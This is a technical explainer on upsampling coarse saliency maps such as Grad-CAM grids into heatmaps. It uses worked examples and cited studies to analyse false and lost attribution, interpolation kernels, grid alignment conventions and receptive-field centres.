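# Upsampling low-resolution saliency maps: how interpolation creates false attributions and loses true ones

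## From a coarse grid of numbers to a heatmap over the image

A saliency map assigns each part of an input image a number for its importance to a model's output. It usually appears as a heatmap, a translucent layer of colour over the image that is red where the numbers are high and blue where they are low. The number for one pixel, or for one cell in a coarser grid, is called an attribution.

People who build or rely on image classifiers make these maps because a correct label can rest on the wrong evidence. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) mention models that predicted horses from copyright watermarks and pneumonia from metal tokens, and note that heatmaps are now widely used in medical imaging. Ecologists worry about miscounting a protected species. In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues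 (2025) trained a detector to find harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, and used heatmaps to trace one false alarm to a patch of black ice.

An exercise in Birchfield's textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) illustrates how well this can work. Birchfield trained a small network to tell cats from cars after pasting a 5×5 white square into the corner of every training picture of a car. The network scored 98.0% on test images with the square and 63.0% on images without it. On the images with the square, the highest point of the heatmap always fell inside the square, whereas for a network trained without the square it never did. However, even a map with very low resolution can point at a corner, so this exercise doesn't test how well heatmaps show fine detail.

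The most direct kind of saliency map has the same resolution as the input image. It takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. But these maps are noisy, and *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) found that they barely depend on the class, so in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" look nearly the same. Methods that do separate the classes mostly take their numbers from deep inside the network, where the grid is small.

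### How Grad-CAM arrives at 49 numbers

A convolutional network passes an image through layers of small filters. Each layer produces a stack of feature maps, each a grid recording how strongly one learned pattern was detected at each position. The network periodically halves the width and height of these grids. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, does this five times, so an image 224 pixels wide shrinks to 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7. VGG-16, an older classifier, halves them only four times before its last convolutional layer, which produces 14×14 feature maps.

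In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM), the first method to turn these small grids into class-specific heatmaps. They devised it for networks that pool each feature map into a single number and then take a weighted sum of those numbers for each class. Applying the class weights before summing over positions gives the same class score, and it produces a grid in which each cell holds its share of that score. To get a picture, they recommended "simply upsampling" the grid to the size of the image, which means using the coarse grid to compute a value for every image pixel.

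Grad-CAM extends the idea to convolutional networks of any design. Write $y^c$ for the score of class $c$ before the network converts scores into probabilities, $A^k$ for feature map number $k$, and $Z$ for the number of positions in a feature map. Each feature map gets one weight, the average of the gradients over all its positions:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

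The coarse grid is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero (the function ReLU does this):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Two invented feature maps of 2×2 positions are enough to follow the arithmetic.

```
         feature map     gradients     average
map 1      9   0           1   1          2
           1   3           2   4

map 2      2   5          -2   0         -1
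           2   6          -1  -1
```

The top-left cell is 2×9 − 1×2 = 16, and the top-right cell is 2×0 − 1×5 = −5. The two lower cells are 2×1 − 1×2 = 0 and 2×3 − 1×6 = 0. ReLU turns the −5 into 0, which leaves a grid with 16 in one corner and 0 elsewhere. Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negatives because they want only the features that raise the score of the chosen class, and they reason that negative cells probably belong to some other object. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and located objects less well. In a real ResNet-50, the sum runs over 2,048 feature maps and produces a 7×7 grid of 49 numbers.

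The coarse grid can contain errors that no upsampling method will correct. Draelos and Carin object to Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients. In the example, multiplying the value at each position by its own gradient instead gives 5 in the top-left cell and 6 in the bottom-right, so Grad-CAM assigned zero to the cell that contributes most. The two calculations agree in networks like ResNet-50, which average each feature map and then apply a single layer of weights, because the gradient is the same at every position. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image and found that most methods in the CAM family still gave positive scores there.

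Taking the numbers from an earlier layer, where the grid is finer, can improve localization. Zhou and colleagues compared GoogLeNet, whose last grid is 7×7, with a version they had cut back to 14×14. The share of images for which none of the five best guesses had both the right label and a well-placed box fell from 49.34% to 43.00%, even though the cut-back network was slightly worse at naming the objects. They had also added a layer and retrained, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the grid, but they attributed the difference to it. However, early layers respond to edges and textures of any kind. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM distinguishes classes much less well at shallower layers, and they chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between meaning and position.

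### Why other methods are coarse as well

Vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks, first cut the image into square patches and then process each patch as a unit. With patches of 16×16 pixels, a 224×224 image becomes 14×14 patches, so a map of patch scores has 196 values. *[CLS] is Not Enough (2026)*, a study of networks that name several objects in one photograph, reports that activation maps failed on very small targets such as a fork or a remote control, and attributes this to the patch resolution. Patch maps are now also used in models that combine images with text. In *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, Zimmermann and Boussard found that such models' maps of the similarity between patches and words were fragile and often misleading.

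*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) needs no access to the inside of the model. It draws a small grid of random zeros and ones, enlarges it by bilinear interpolation until it is larger than the image, and crops it to the image's size at a random offset of up to one cell. It multiplies the photograph by this mask, darkening parts of the image, and records the model's score. After many masks, the importance of a pixel is the score-weighted average of the mask values at that pixel, divided by the average mask value. The grid is small because masking pixels one by one can make the scores jump erratically and leaves far too many possible masks to sample. A 224×224 image has 2^50,176 of them, compared with 2^49 for a 7×7 grid. The random offsets avoid fixed grid lines, but no single mask can isolate an area much smaller than a cell.

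Zhou and colleagues also ran LIME on their seals. LIME divides the image into segments with a segmentation algorithm, hides random sets of them, and records the model's scores. It then fits a formula in which each visible segment adds a fixed amount to the score, and assigns that amount to the whole segment. LIME therefore needs no interpolation and its maps have crisp edges, but the edges come from the segmentation algorithm and may bear little relation to what the model used.

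### The steps from grid to picture

For the methods that end in a regular grid, five operations lie between the numbers and the heatmap.

1. Place the grid on the image, by deciding which point of the image each value belongs to. Draelos and Carin consider this legitimate because convolutional networks typically preserve spatial relationships: the top-left cell does summarise the top-left of the photograph.
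2. Apply a kernel, the weighting function that says how much each nearby cell contributes to a pixel.
3. Rescale the values, usually by subtracting the smallest and dividing by the range, so that they run from 0 to 1.
4. Convert each value to a colour.
5. Lay the colours over the photograph with some transparency.

The order of the second and third steps varies. In the seal study, Zhou and colleagues upsample bilinearly and then rescale. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, rescale a 14×14 Grad-CAM grid first and then upsample it bilinearly to 224×224. The seal study lists upsampling among the choices to which CAM maps are sensitive. Ahmed and Syfullah note that a cell covering 16×16 pixels cannot resolve the boundaries of individual fingers, which matters because some signs differ only in the bend of one finger. Their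 network most often confused two signs whose difference is finer than the grid.

Coarse grids remain the normal case in the methods literature too. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers that propose or analyse methods of this family. Most of the methods share Grad-CAM's weighted sum and differ in how they compute the weights. The review names the coarseness of the final layer as a limitation of Grad-CAM and devotes a category to variants that try to recover finer detail. The popular method Score-CAM uses upsampled feature maps as masks to compute its weights, so interpolation affects the result before the heatmap is drawn. Upsampling itself has had little scrutiny. In *Attribution Upsampling should Redistribute, Not Interpolate*, Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2026) complain that the field has treated it as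 "a solved problem".

The 2×2 grid from the Grad-CAM example shows what the kernel does. Suppose the image is 4×4 pixels, so that each cell of the grid covers a block of 2×2 pixels. The simplest kernel copies each cell's value to every pixel in its block. The bilinear kernel mixes the values of the nearest cells, giving closer cells more weight. With each cell at the centre of its block, and the outermost values held constant up to the edge of the image, the two kernels give the following results.

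```
 coarse grid      copied into blocks      bilinear

   16   0           16  16 |  0   0       16  12 |  4   0
    0   0           16  16 |  0   0       12   9 |  3   0
                    -------+-------       -------+-------
                     0   0 |  0   0        4   3 |  1   0
                     0   0 |  0   0        0   0 |  0   0
```

The sum of the attribution values over a set of pixels is their mass. After copying, the top-left block has a mass of 4×16 = 64 and the other blocks have none. After bilinear interpolation the top-left block keeps 16 + 12 + 12 + 9 = 49. The block to its right now holds 7, the block below it 7, and the diagonal neighbour 1. The total is still 64, but 15 of it lies in blocks whose cells were zero. Mass that upsampling moves from one block into its neighbours is leakage. Copying avoids it, at the price of a blocky picture that is no better informed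 about where inside the block the importance lay. (Nor is the block an exact record of what the cell responded to. In a deep network the receptive field of a cell, the region of the image that can influence it, usually extends well beyond the block.)

At full size, a 7×7 grid holds 49 numbers and a 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels, or 1,024 pixels for each number. A fixed kernel adds no information about the model, because its weights depend only on distances. Anyone who has the 49 numbers and knows the kernel can reproduce the enlarged map without the network or the photograph. The kernel produces the smooth contours of a typical heatmap, so even when they seem to follow an animal's back or the rim of a cup, they can match it only as closely as 49 numbers allow.

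Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2025) illustrate the consequence in *On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness* with images of a square, a triangle and a circle. They knew which regions mattered to the model, and these differed from shape to shape. But the saliency maps, enlarged from a grid 7 cells wide to an image 224 pixels wide, came out the same for all three.

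## Telling false attribution from lost attribution

An enlarged map can show a pixel as more or less important than it was to the model. Buono and colleagues named these two errors in a 2025 workshop paper. An α-patch is an area where the map shows importance that the model did not give it. They also call this a false positive, an error of commission or a Type I error. A β-patch is an area where true importance is missing from the map, also called a false negative, an error of omission or a Type II error.

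Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its pneumonia model relies on the metal tokens in some X-rays. If it does, but the map leaves a token blue, lost attribution hides the defect. If the model uses only the lung next to the token, but the enlarged map colors both red, false attribution makes a sound model look defective.

The workshop paper illustrated the patches with pictures only. In their 2026 paper on upsampling, Buono and colleagues replaced them with an amount for each pixel. Write $\tilde A(x)$ for the value displayed at pixel $x$ and $A^*(x)$ for the true one. The false attribution α and the lost attribution β are

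$$\alpha(x) = \max\big(0,\ |\tilde A(x)| - |A^*(x)|\big), \qquad \beta(x) = \max\big(0,\ |A^*(x)| - |\tilde A(x)|\big)$$

A pixel with a true value of 1 and a displayed value of 3 has α = 2 and β = 0. If the displayed value is 0 instead, α = 0 and β = 1. At most one of the two can be positive, because the two differences are negatives of each other and taking the maximum with zero replaces the negative one with zero. If the true and displayed magnitudes match, both are zero.

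### Mass as a lower bound on error

At each pixel, α minus β equals the displayed magnitude minus the true one. If neither map contains negative values, total α minus total β over a block also equals the block's displayed mass minus its true mass. Total α and total β can't be negative, so a block with 5 units too much mass contains at least 5 units of false attribution, and a block with 5 units too little has lost at least 5 units of true attribution. Buono and colleagues prove this for every block.

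The bound can be far below the real error. In the bilinear example of the previous section, the top-left block ended up with the values 16, 12, 12 and 9, a mass of 49 instead of 64. If the true value was 16 at all four pixels, β is 0 + 4 + 4 + 7 = 15 and α is 0, which matches the deficit of 15. But if all 64 units belonged to the first pixel, β is 48 and α is 12 + 12 + 9 = 33, although the deficit is still 15.

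A block can have the right mass even when every pixel in it is wrong. For example, a block of four pixels with the true values (4, 0, 0, 0) might be displayed as (1, 1, 1, 1). The mass is 4 in both cases, but the first pixel has lost 3 and the other three have gained 1 each, so total β and total α are both 3. In general, if the true importance is spread evenly over a fraction $f$ of a block and the display is flat, both totals equal $(1-f)$ times the block's mass. For a target that fills an 8×8 corner of a 32×32 block, $f$ is 1/16, and 94% of the mass is in the wrong place. Buono and colleagues propose upsampling that conserves the mass of each block. This brings the lower bound to zero, but the errors still depend on where in the block the mass goes.

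A good reason to report α and β separately is that adding them into a single score rewards blank maps. If every pixel of the example block has the same displayed value $c$, somewhere between 0 and 4, total α is $3c$ and total β is $4-c$. Their sum, $4+2c$, is smallest when $c$ is 0, so a map that omits the target altogether would score better than one that displays the correct average.

### Three places where error enters

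The formulas measure a mismatch without separating its three possible causes. The method may compute a wrong value for a cell, a single value cannot record how importance varies inside the block, and the kernel changes values when it enlarges the grid.

We can separate these contributions when the true values are known. Averaging the true values over the block gives the value a perfect cell would have. Copying the actual cell value to every pixel shows what the method contributed, and comparing that copy with the enlarged map shows what the kernel contributed. The example below keeps the true values (4, 0, 0, 0) but assumes the method produced a cell value of 2 instead of 1, and that bilinear interpolation then mixed it with neighbouring cells of value 0.

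```
                              pixel 1   pixel 2   pixel 3   pixel 4
truth                            4         0         0         0
perfect cell value, copied       1         1         1         1
actual cell value, copied        2         2         2         2
after bilinear enlargement       2        1.5       1.5      1.125

change from summarising         -3        +1        +1        +1
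change from the wrong value     +1        +1        +1        +1
change from enlarging            0       -0.5      -0.5     -0.875
total                           -2       +1.5      +1.5     +1.125
```

The changes add up exactly at every pixel, but they can cancel each other out. The block has β = 2 and α = 4.125. A perfect cell value without interpolation would have given β = 3, so the method's mistake happened to reduce the lost attribution. You therefore can't tell from the final totals alone which step to repair.

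### Coarse values that are already wrong

In the small Grad-CAM example of the previous section, averaging the gradients produced the grid (16, 0, 0, 0), while multiplying each value by its own gradient produced (5, 0, 0, 6). Draelos and Carin call the second calculation HiResCAM and prove that it gives each position's true contribution to the class score when the network ends in one fully connected layer. In such a network, the score is a constant plus a sum of terms, each a feature value times a weight. The gradient with respect to a feature value is its weight, so gradient times value equals the term, and adding the terms at one position gives that position's contribution. If the example comes from such a network, Grad-CAM's top-left cell has α = 11 and its bottom-right cell has β = 6 before any upsampling.

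Grad-CAM has only one weight for each feature map, so it can scale the whole map or flip its sign, but it cannot raise one position and lower another. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the resulting error. It arranges the gradients in a table with one row per position and one column per feature map. Grad-CAM in effect replaces every entry with the average of its column. The paper compares this with the best approximation that uses one spatial pattern for all feature maps and one multiplier for each. Grad-CAM's worst-case error in predicting how the score responds to small changes in the feature maps is always at least as large, and the two errors are equal only if the best pattern is flat, as it is at the last layer of a ResNet. In the example with two feature maps, the squared gradients sum to 28, of which averaging discards 8 and the best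 single pattern discards 2.7.

Draelos and Carin measured the error on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection with outlined objects, using two networks modified to end in one fully connected layer. The average distance between Grad-CAM's map and the locations the model used ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero, because its own output served as the truth. These distances don't distinguish false from lost attribution, but a comparison by crowd workers gives a hint. Shown 250 pairs of maps, the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlight bigger for most classes (71% against 14% for dogs), though the reverse was true for potted plants (22% against 68%). They also found Grad-CAM's maps more focused on the named object for most classes, so the less accurate map often looked like the better explanation.

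Attribution to a region is false if the model cannot use that region. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built such a model from a version of VGG-16 whose last feature maps have 14×14 cells. They permanently set the connections from the bottom nine rows of cells to zero. The receptive fields of the remaining cells extend downwards, so the network could still use the top 170 rows of pixels, but the lowest 54 rows, 24% of the image, had no influence on its output. The network still classified well, with the right label among its top five predictions for 87.0% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the cut.

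They then tested it on 100 composite photographs with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the dead zone, and on 100 generated pictures of stacked animals. To measure the dead zone's share of each map, they took the square root of the sum of the squared values in the dead zone and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. A uniform map would score √(54/224), or 49%. These are the averages for the composites.

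| Method | Activity in the dead zone |
|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 19.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% |

Eigen-CAM, which finds the dominant pattern in the feature maps without using the class score, did slightly worse than a uniform map. Results were similar on the generated pictures.

Interpolation cannot explain these numbers. The fifth row of cells is the lowest connected one, and bilinear interpolation spreads its values no further than the centre of the sixth row, which is 88 pixels from the top and more than 80 pixels above the dead zone. The false attribution must come from the grid itself, where unconnected cells received positive values because their feature maps were active. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that this should be expected in a much simpler network with random weights. If that network has more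 than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's average value is positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the half that the network cannot use.

HiResCAM has a perfect score, but it can still lose true attribution. Its map is zero from row 89 downwards, which is 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image is dead. The network can use the strip in between, which covers 37% of the image, so any importance the strip had for a prediction is lost attribution. The loss arises because the map treats each cell as a summary of its own block, when the connected cells also respond to pixels far below theirs. The zeros for the disconnected cells are correct, since those cells contribute nothing.

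Methods that hide random parts of the image have their own source of wrong values, which *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods (2022)* calls "saliency misattribution". When a relevant and an irrelevant cell are visible together, both get credit for the score. Suppose each cell is visible in half of the masks, independently of the others, and the score is 1 whenever one particular cell is visible and 0 otherwise. The RISE formula gives each cell the average score over the masks in which it was visible, so the relevant cell gets 1 and every other cell gets 0.5. If all irrelevant cells got exactly 0.5, subtracting the smallest value would remove the error. With a limited number of masks, however, some irrelevant cells are visible with the relevant cell more often than others, and the differences remain as noise.

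### Detail lost inside a cell

Even an exact cell value leaves most of the block unknown. The blocks (4, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 4, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) all average 1, so a kernel cannot recover the original block from that value. Choosing between them requires more information from the image or the model.

Negative values make the loss worse. In the block (2, −2, 0, 0), one pixel raises the class score and another lowers it by the same amount. The average is zero, so the block looks the same as one whose pixels have no effect on the score. If the neighbouring cells are also zero, every kernel produces zeros, with β = 4 and α = 0. If they are not, the kernel fills the block with values from other parts of the image. Conserving mass doesn't help, since any share of zero is zero.

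These examples make real methods look better than they are, because Grad-CAM doesn't start from a correct map of pixels and average it. But they show a limit that better cell values can't overcome. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues quantify it by noting that a target that covers a fraction $\rho$ of the image occupies about $\rho$ times the number of cells. On a 7×7 grid, a target that covers 2% of the image occupies roughly one cell, and no choice of weights can locate it within that cell. The target's position relative to the grid also matters, because after bilinear enlargement the highest point of the map lies at the centre of a cell. A target less than 32 pixels wide can fit between two centres, and then the peak misses it however good the 49 values are.

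### One map for a square, a triangle and a circle

Bilinear interpolation doesn't make different grids identical, so it can't explain the identical maps for the three shapes. Buono and colleagues attribute them to interpolation, which they write "cannot distinguish what the model attends to from what it ignores". The pixels at the corner of the enlarged map have exactly the corner cell's value. The next cell's value can be calculated from that value and the pixels between the first two centres, and so on across the grid. All 49 values can be recovered this way, so identical maps require identical grids. (If the maps were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the grids may differ by a constant or a factor.) Maps that merely look alike come from grids that are nearly alike, because a difference in one cell is almost as large at that cell's centre in the enlarged map. The three shapes were therefore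 already indistinguishable in the raw 7×7 grids, which the figure includes.

Summarising alone could cause this. Each image has one shape in the centre, and the labels "square-50" and "circle-50" probably give its size in pixels. If the true attribution is 1 inside the shape and 0 outside, averaging it perfectly over blocks of 32×32 pixels gives nonzero values only in the central cell and its eight neighbours.

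| Shape | Central cell | Four cells beside it | Four diagonal cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, 50 pixels wide | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Circle, 50 pixels across | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The central block lies entirely inside both shapes, and no cell differs by more than about 0.07, which few readers would notice in a heatmap. The attribution method may have added errors of its own, but a different fixed kernel could not have recovered the square's corners. Interpolation still causes leakage in these images, but the identical maps are poor evidence of it.

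The ground truth in this figure is the filled-in outline of the shape. To make the model's gradients match it more closely, Buono and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective equal to 0.1 times the sum of the squared gradients at all pixels outside the shape. This pushes the model's sensitivity to the background towards zero, but it doesn't make the model use every pixel inside the shape. A network could tell a square from a circle by the corners alone. Measurements of false attribution outside the outline are therefore well founded, but where attribution appears to be lost inside it, the model may never have needed those pixels.

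### Weaknesses of the definitions

Because the formulas compare magnitudes, they ignore a reversed sign. A pixel that lowers the score by 4 but is displayed as raising it by 4 has α = 0 and β = 0. The mass bound fails for the same reason, since the displayed mass exceeds the true mass by 8 but the formulas give no false attribution. Calculating the errors separately for positive and negative values would fix this. The example would then have 4 units of positive importance falsely added and 4 units of negative importance lost. For Grad-CAM, which sets negative cells to zero, the more common result is that negative importance counts as lost.

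The formulas also don't account for distance. If the truth is (4, 0, 0, 0) and the map displays (0, 4, 0, 0), the map is off by only one pixel, but α and β are both 4, worse than the 3 and 3 of the flat display. Both maps must also be in the same units. Halving every displayed value creates lost attribution without moving anything, so the result depends on how the maps were rescaled.

The most serious difficulty is knowing the true attribution. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) call it "fundamentally ill-defined" for real photographs, because it depends on what a particular network has learned, which is what the map should reveal. Outlines drawn by people don't solve the problem, because a model may recognise a train by its tracks or a boat by the water. Draelos and Carin therefore argue that overlap with the object's outline should never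 be used to judge whether an explanation is correct.

Results from Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues support this caution, showing that a map can overlap more with the object while following the model's calculation less closely. Their method keeps only the few strongest spatial patterns in the gradients, whereas HiResCAM keeps the whole gradient. On real images, even the five strongest patterns hold only 63–69% of the squared gradient. Yet at the same layer of a network trained on brain scans, their method located tumours better, with maps 2.19 times as concentrated on the tumour as a uniform map, compared with 2.02 for HiResCAM and 1.65 for Grad-CAM.

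The remaining option is to construct test cases in which part of the correct attribution is known. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All classes used the same backgrounds, so the background could not help the classifier, and the models still reached about 99% accuracy. Any attribution to the background is therefore an error. As with the penalised network, it is less certain which pixels of the shape the models used, so such tests are generally better at exposing false attribution than at proving that attribution was lost.

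Some measures are designed to detect only one of the two errors. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods (2025)*, a study of medical images, uses the "false positive attribution rate", the share of a map's mass that lies outside a ground-truth mask. For the block (1, 1, 1, 1) with only the first pixel in the mask, the rate is 3/4. An advantage of the rate is that it does not depend on units, since doubling every value leaves it unchanged. But it cannot detect lost attribution. If the true values are 4 in the first pixel and 4 in a cell on the other side of the image, and the map displays only the first, the rate is zero.

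Tests that don't use a mask can have the opposite problem and miss false attribution. In their workshop paper, Buono and colleagues suggest multiplying the image by the map and checking whether the model still makes the same decision. The decision should change if the map has lost something the model needs, but false attribution only leaves more of the image visible. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that a map of all ones gets the best possible score on Average Drop, a widely used test of this kind.

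## Placing the grid on the image

The calculations so far assume that each cell sits at the center of its block. If the software places the grid anywhere else, the whole heatmap shifts. The map then gains false attribution on one side of the target and loses true attribution on the other, whichever interpolation kernel is used.

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) measured this error almost in isolation. They built a detector for AI-generated photographs in marketplace reviews and tested its saliency maps on 368 photographs in which an AI tool had edited a known region. The detector's preprocessing shrinks the shorter side of a photograph to 336 pixels and keeps only the central square, but the evaluation code stretched the 24×24 grid over the whole photograph. In a 448×336 photograph, the square runs from pixel 56 to pixel 392, so the stretched map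 is wrong by 56 pixels, or four cells, at its left and right edges and correct in the middle.

When they put the same maps back inside the square, the highest point of their preferred map fell inside the edited region in 53.0% of cases instead of 36.4%. Better alignment explains only part of this gain. Random maps also improved, from 3.5% to 6.8%, presumably because the edited region fills more of the square than of the whole photograph.

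### Aligned corners and half-pixel centres

Even with the right crop, there are two common ways to lay a row of cells over a row of pixels. The half-pixel convention treats cells and pixels as squares and matches the outer edges of the grid to the outer edges of the image. The aligned-corners convention matches the centres of the first and last cells to the centres of the first and last pixels. PyTorch's widely used resizing function, *torch.nn.functional.interpolate*, offers both through the option `align_corners`, which defaults to False, the half-pixel convention.

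ONNX's *Resize*, part of a standard format for exchanging neural networks, specifies the arithmetic. Suppose $n$ cells cover $N$ pixels, numbered from 0. Pixel $x$ takes its value from position $g$ in the grid:

$$g_{\text{half-pixel}} = \frac{x+0.5}{N/n} - 0.5, \qquad g_{\text{aligned}} = x\,\frac{n-1}{N-1}$$

Setting $g$ equal to a cell's number and solving for $x$ gives the pixel position of that cell's centre. For 7 cells on 224 pixels, cell $i$ is centred at $32i + 15.5$ under the half-pixel convention and at $223i/6$ with aligned corners.

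```
cell                 0      1      2      3      4      5      6
half-pixel         15.5   47.5   79.5  111.5  143.5  175.5  207.5
aligned corners     0.0   37.2   74.3  111.5  148.7  185.8  223.0
difference        -15.5  -10.3   -5.2    0.0   +5.2  +10.3  +15.5
```

Aligning the corners therefore stretches the map outwards by up to half a block. The middle cell does not move, so a test photograph with the object in the centre will not reveal the problem. The outer cells also lose influence. A corner cell's weights, summed over all pixels, total 1,024 under the half-pixel convention but only 364 with aligned corners, so the upsampled map loses some of the importance in the corners of the image.

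In the forum thread *Bilinear interpolation behavior SimpleITK*, a user enlarged a 2×2 array to 4×4 and got the same result from OpenCV's resize function as from PyTorch's default. The user's call to SimpleITK, a medical-imaging library, placed the first cell on the first pixel and filled the last row and column with zeros, which on a heatmap would erase the attribution there.

### Receptive-field centres

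The half-pixel convention puts each value in the middle of its block, but the pixels that produced the value may have their centre somewhere else. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the position from three properties of each layer: the width $k$ of its filters, the stride $s$ (how far the filter moves between neighbouring outputs) and the padding $p$ (how many zeros the network adds before the first pixel). Along one axis, the receptive field of cell $i$ has its centre at

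$$c(i) = S\,i + \sum_l \Big(\frac{k_l-1}{2} - p_l\Big)\,S_{l-1}$$

Here $S_{l-1}$ is the product of the strides before layer $l$, which gives the spacing of that layer's inputs in image pixels, and $S$ is the product of all strides. Each layer's first filter starts $p$ positions before the edge, and its center is $(k-1)/2$ positions after its start. If $p = (k-1)/2$, the layer adds no shift.

```
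                          width   padding   spacing   shift
VGG-16
  all convolutions          3        1      1 to 16    0
  pooling 1                 2        0         1       0.5
  pooling 2                 2        0         2       1
  pooling 3                 2        0         4       2
  pooling 4                 2        0         8       4
  pooling 5                 2        0        16       8
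  total                                               15.5

ResNet-50 with PyTorch padding
  first convolution         7        3         1       0
  max pooling               3        1         2       0
  3x3 convolutions          3        1      4 to 32    0
  1x1 convolutions          1        0      4 to 32    0
  total                                                0
```

VGG-16's final pooled cells have their centres at $32i + 15.5$, exactly where half-pixel upsampling puts them. Upsampling also correctly places the 14×14 grid before the last pooling layer, whose centres are at $16i + 7.5$. But ResNet-50's cells have their centres at $32i$, from pixel 0 to pixel 192. The same upsampling call therefore moves a ResNet-50 map 15.5 pixels right and 15.5 pixels down, or 22 pixels diagonally.

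The difference comes from how the networks halve their grids. VGG-16 pools pairs of neighbours, so each result lies midway between them. ResNet-50 centres an odd-width filter on every second position, starting with the first, so the filter is never centred on the last. Each of its five halvings repeats this bias toward the left and top.

The padding can differ between two versions of the same network. Araujo and colleagues list the receptive-field width $r$ and the total padding $P$ of the models in TF-Slim, a TensorFlow library. The position of the first cell is $(r-1)/2 - P$, which is $157 - 126 = 31$ for MobileNet, a small classifier for phones.

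| Network | Centre of cell $i$ | Error of half-pixel upsampling |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | $32i + 15.5$ | none |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch padding | $32i$ | 15.5 pixels right and down |
| ResNet-50, TF-Slim | $32i + 2$ | 13.5 pixels right and down |
| MobileNet, TF-Slim | $32i + 31$ | 15.5 pixels left and up |

For the PyTorch ResNet-50, the fix is to read the grid at $g = x/32$ for pixel coordinate $x$, which is the "asymmetric" rule in ONNX. The last cell is centred at pixel 192, and pixels beyond that can keep its value.

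This arithmetic gives the centre of the theoretical receptive field, which ignores how strongly each pixel affects the cell. In TF-Slim's ResNet-50 that field is 483 pixels wide, so even a corner cell can respond to every pixel of a 224-pixel image. But pixels near the centre influence the cell through many more paths than pixels at the rim. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the actual influence follows a Gaussian curve and occupies only a fraction of the theoretical field. The curve peaks at the same centre, so the correction still makes sense for cells in the interior. It is less clearly justified at the top and left edges of a ResNet-50 map, where half of a field centred on pixel 0 lies in the padding, so the pixels that affect the cell are all on one side of its centre.

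### Spreading each cell over its receptive field

If a cell gathers its value from a wide Gaussian region, perhaps the heatmap should return the value to the whole region. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, propose this under the name Gaussian upsampling. They object that bilinear interpolation uses only the nearest cells, although a cell further away may also have responded to the pixel. Their formula adds up contributions from all cells:

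$$L_{xy} = \sum_{i,j} L_{ij}\,\exp\left[-\frac{(x-16i)^2}{2\sigma_X^2} - \frac{(y-16j)^2}{2\sigma_Y^2}\right]$$

The 16 is the spacing, in pixels, of VGG-16's 14×14 grid on a 224-pixel image. The widths come from a Gaussian fitted to the gradients of the last feature map with respect to the pixels, averaged over many images. The fit was close ($R^2 = 0.99$), with $\sigma_X = 31.8$ and $\sigma_Y = 33.4$ pixels.

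The printed formula has two problems of its own. With cells numbered from 0, it centres the Gaussians at $16i$ instead of $16i + 7.5$, which moves the map 7.5 pixels up and to the left. It also doesn't divide by the sum of the weights. A grid of all ones should produce a flat map, but the formula gives about 26 in the middle of the image, 9 in the top-left corner and 4.5 in the bottom-right, which creates a bright centre that isn't in the grid. Shifting the centres and dividing by the sum of the weights at each pixel fixes both problems.

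Kim and colleagues tested the method on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. They kept the half of the pixels with the highest values, hid the rest, and measured the average percentage drop in the model's confidence. Every map hides the same number of pixels, so the wider Gaussian maps can't score well just by hiding less. The third grid in the table uses HiResCAM's calculation.

| Coarse grid | Drop with bilinear | Drop with Gaussian |
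|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 47.9% | 43.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.6% | 47.8% |
| Gradient times value | 79.2% | 39.9% |

Gaussian upsampling helped Grad-CAM a little, hurt Grad-CAM++ a little and improved the third grid enormously. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how smooth the grids already were. Averaging the gradients smooths the first two, while the third has had no smoothing. This is plausible, but it weakens the receptive-field argument. A rough map leaves scattered fragments of the photograph visible, which could confuse the classifier even if they are the right fragments, so any kernel that joins them up might have done well.

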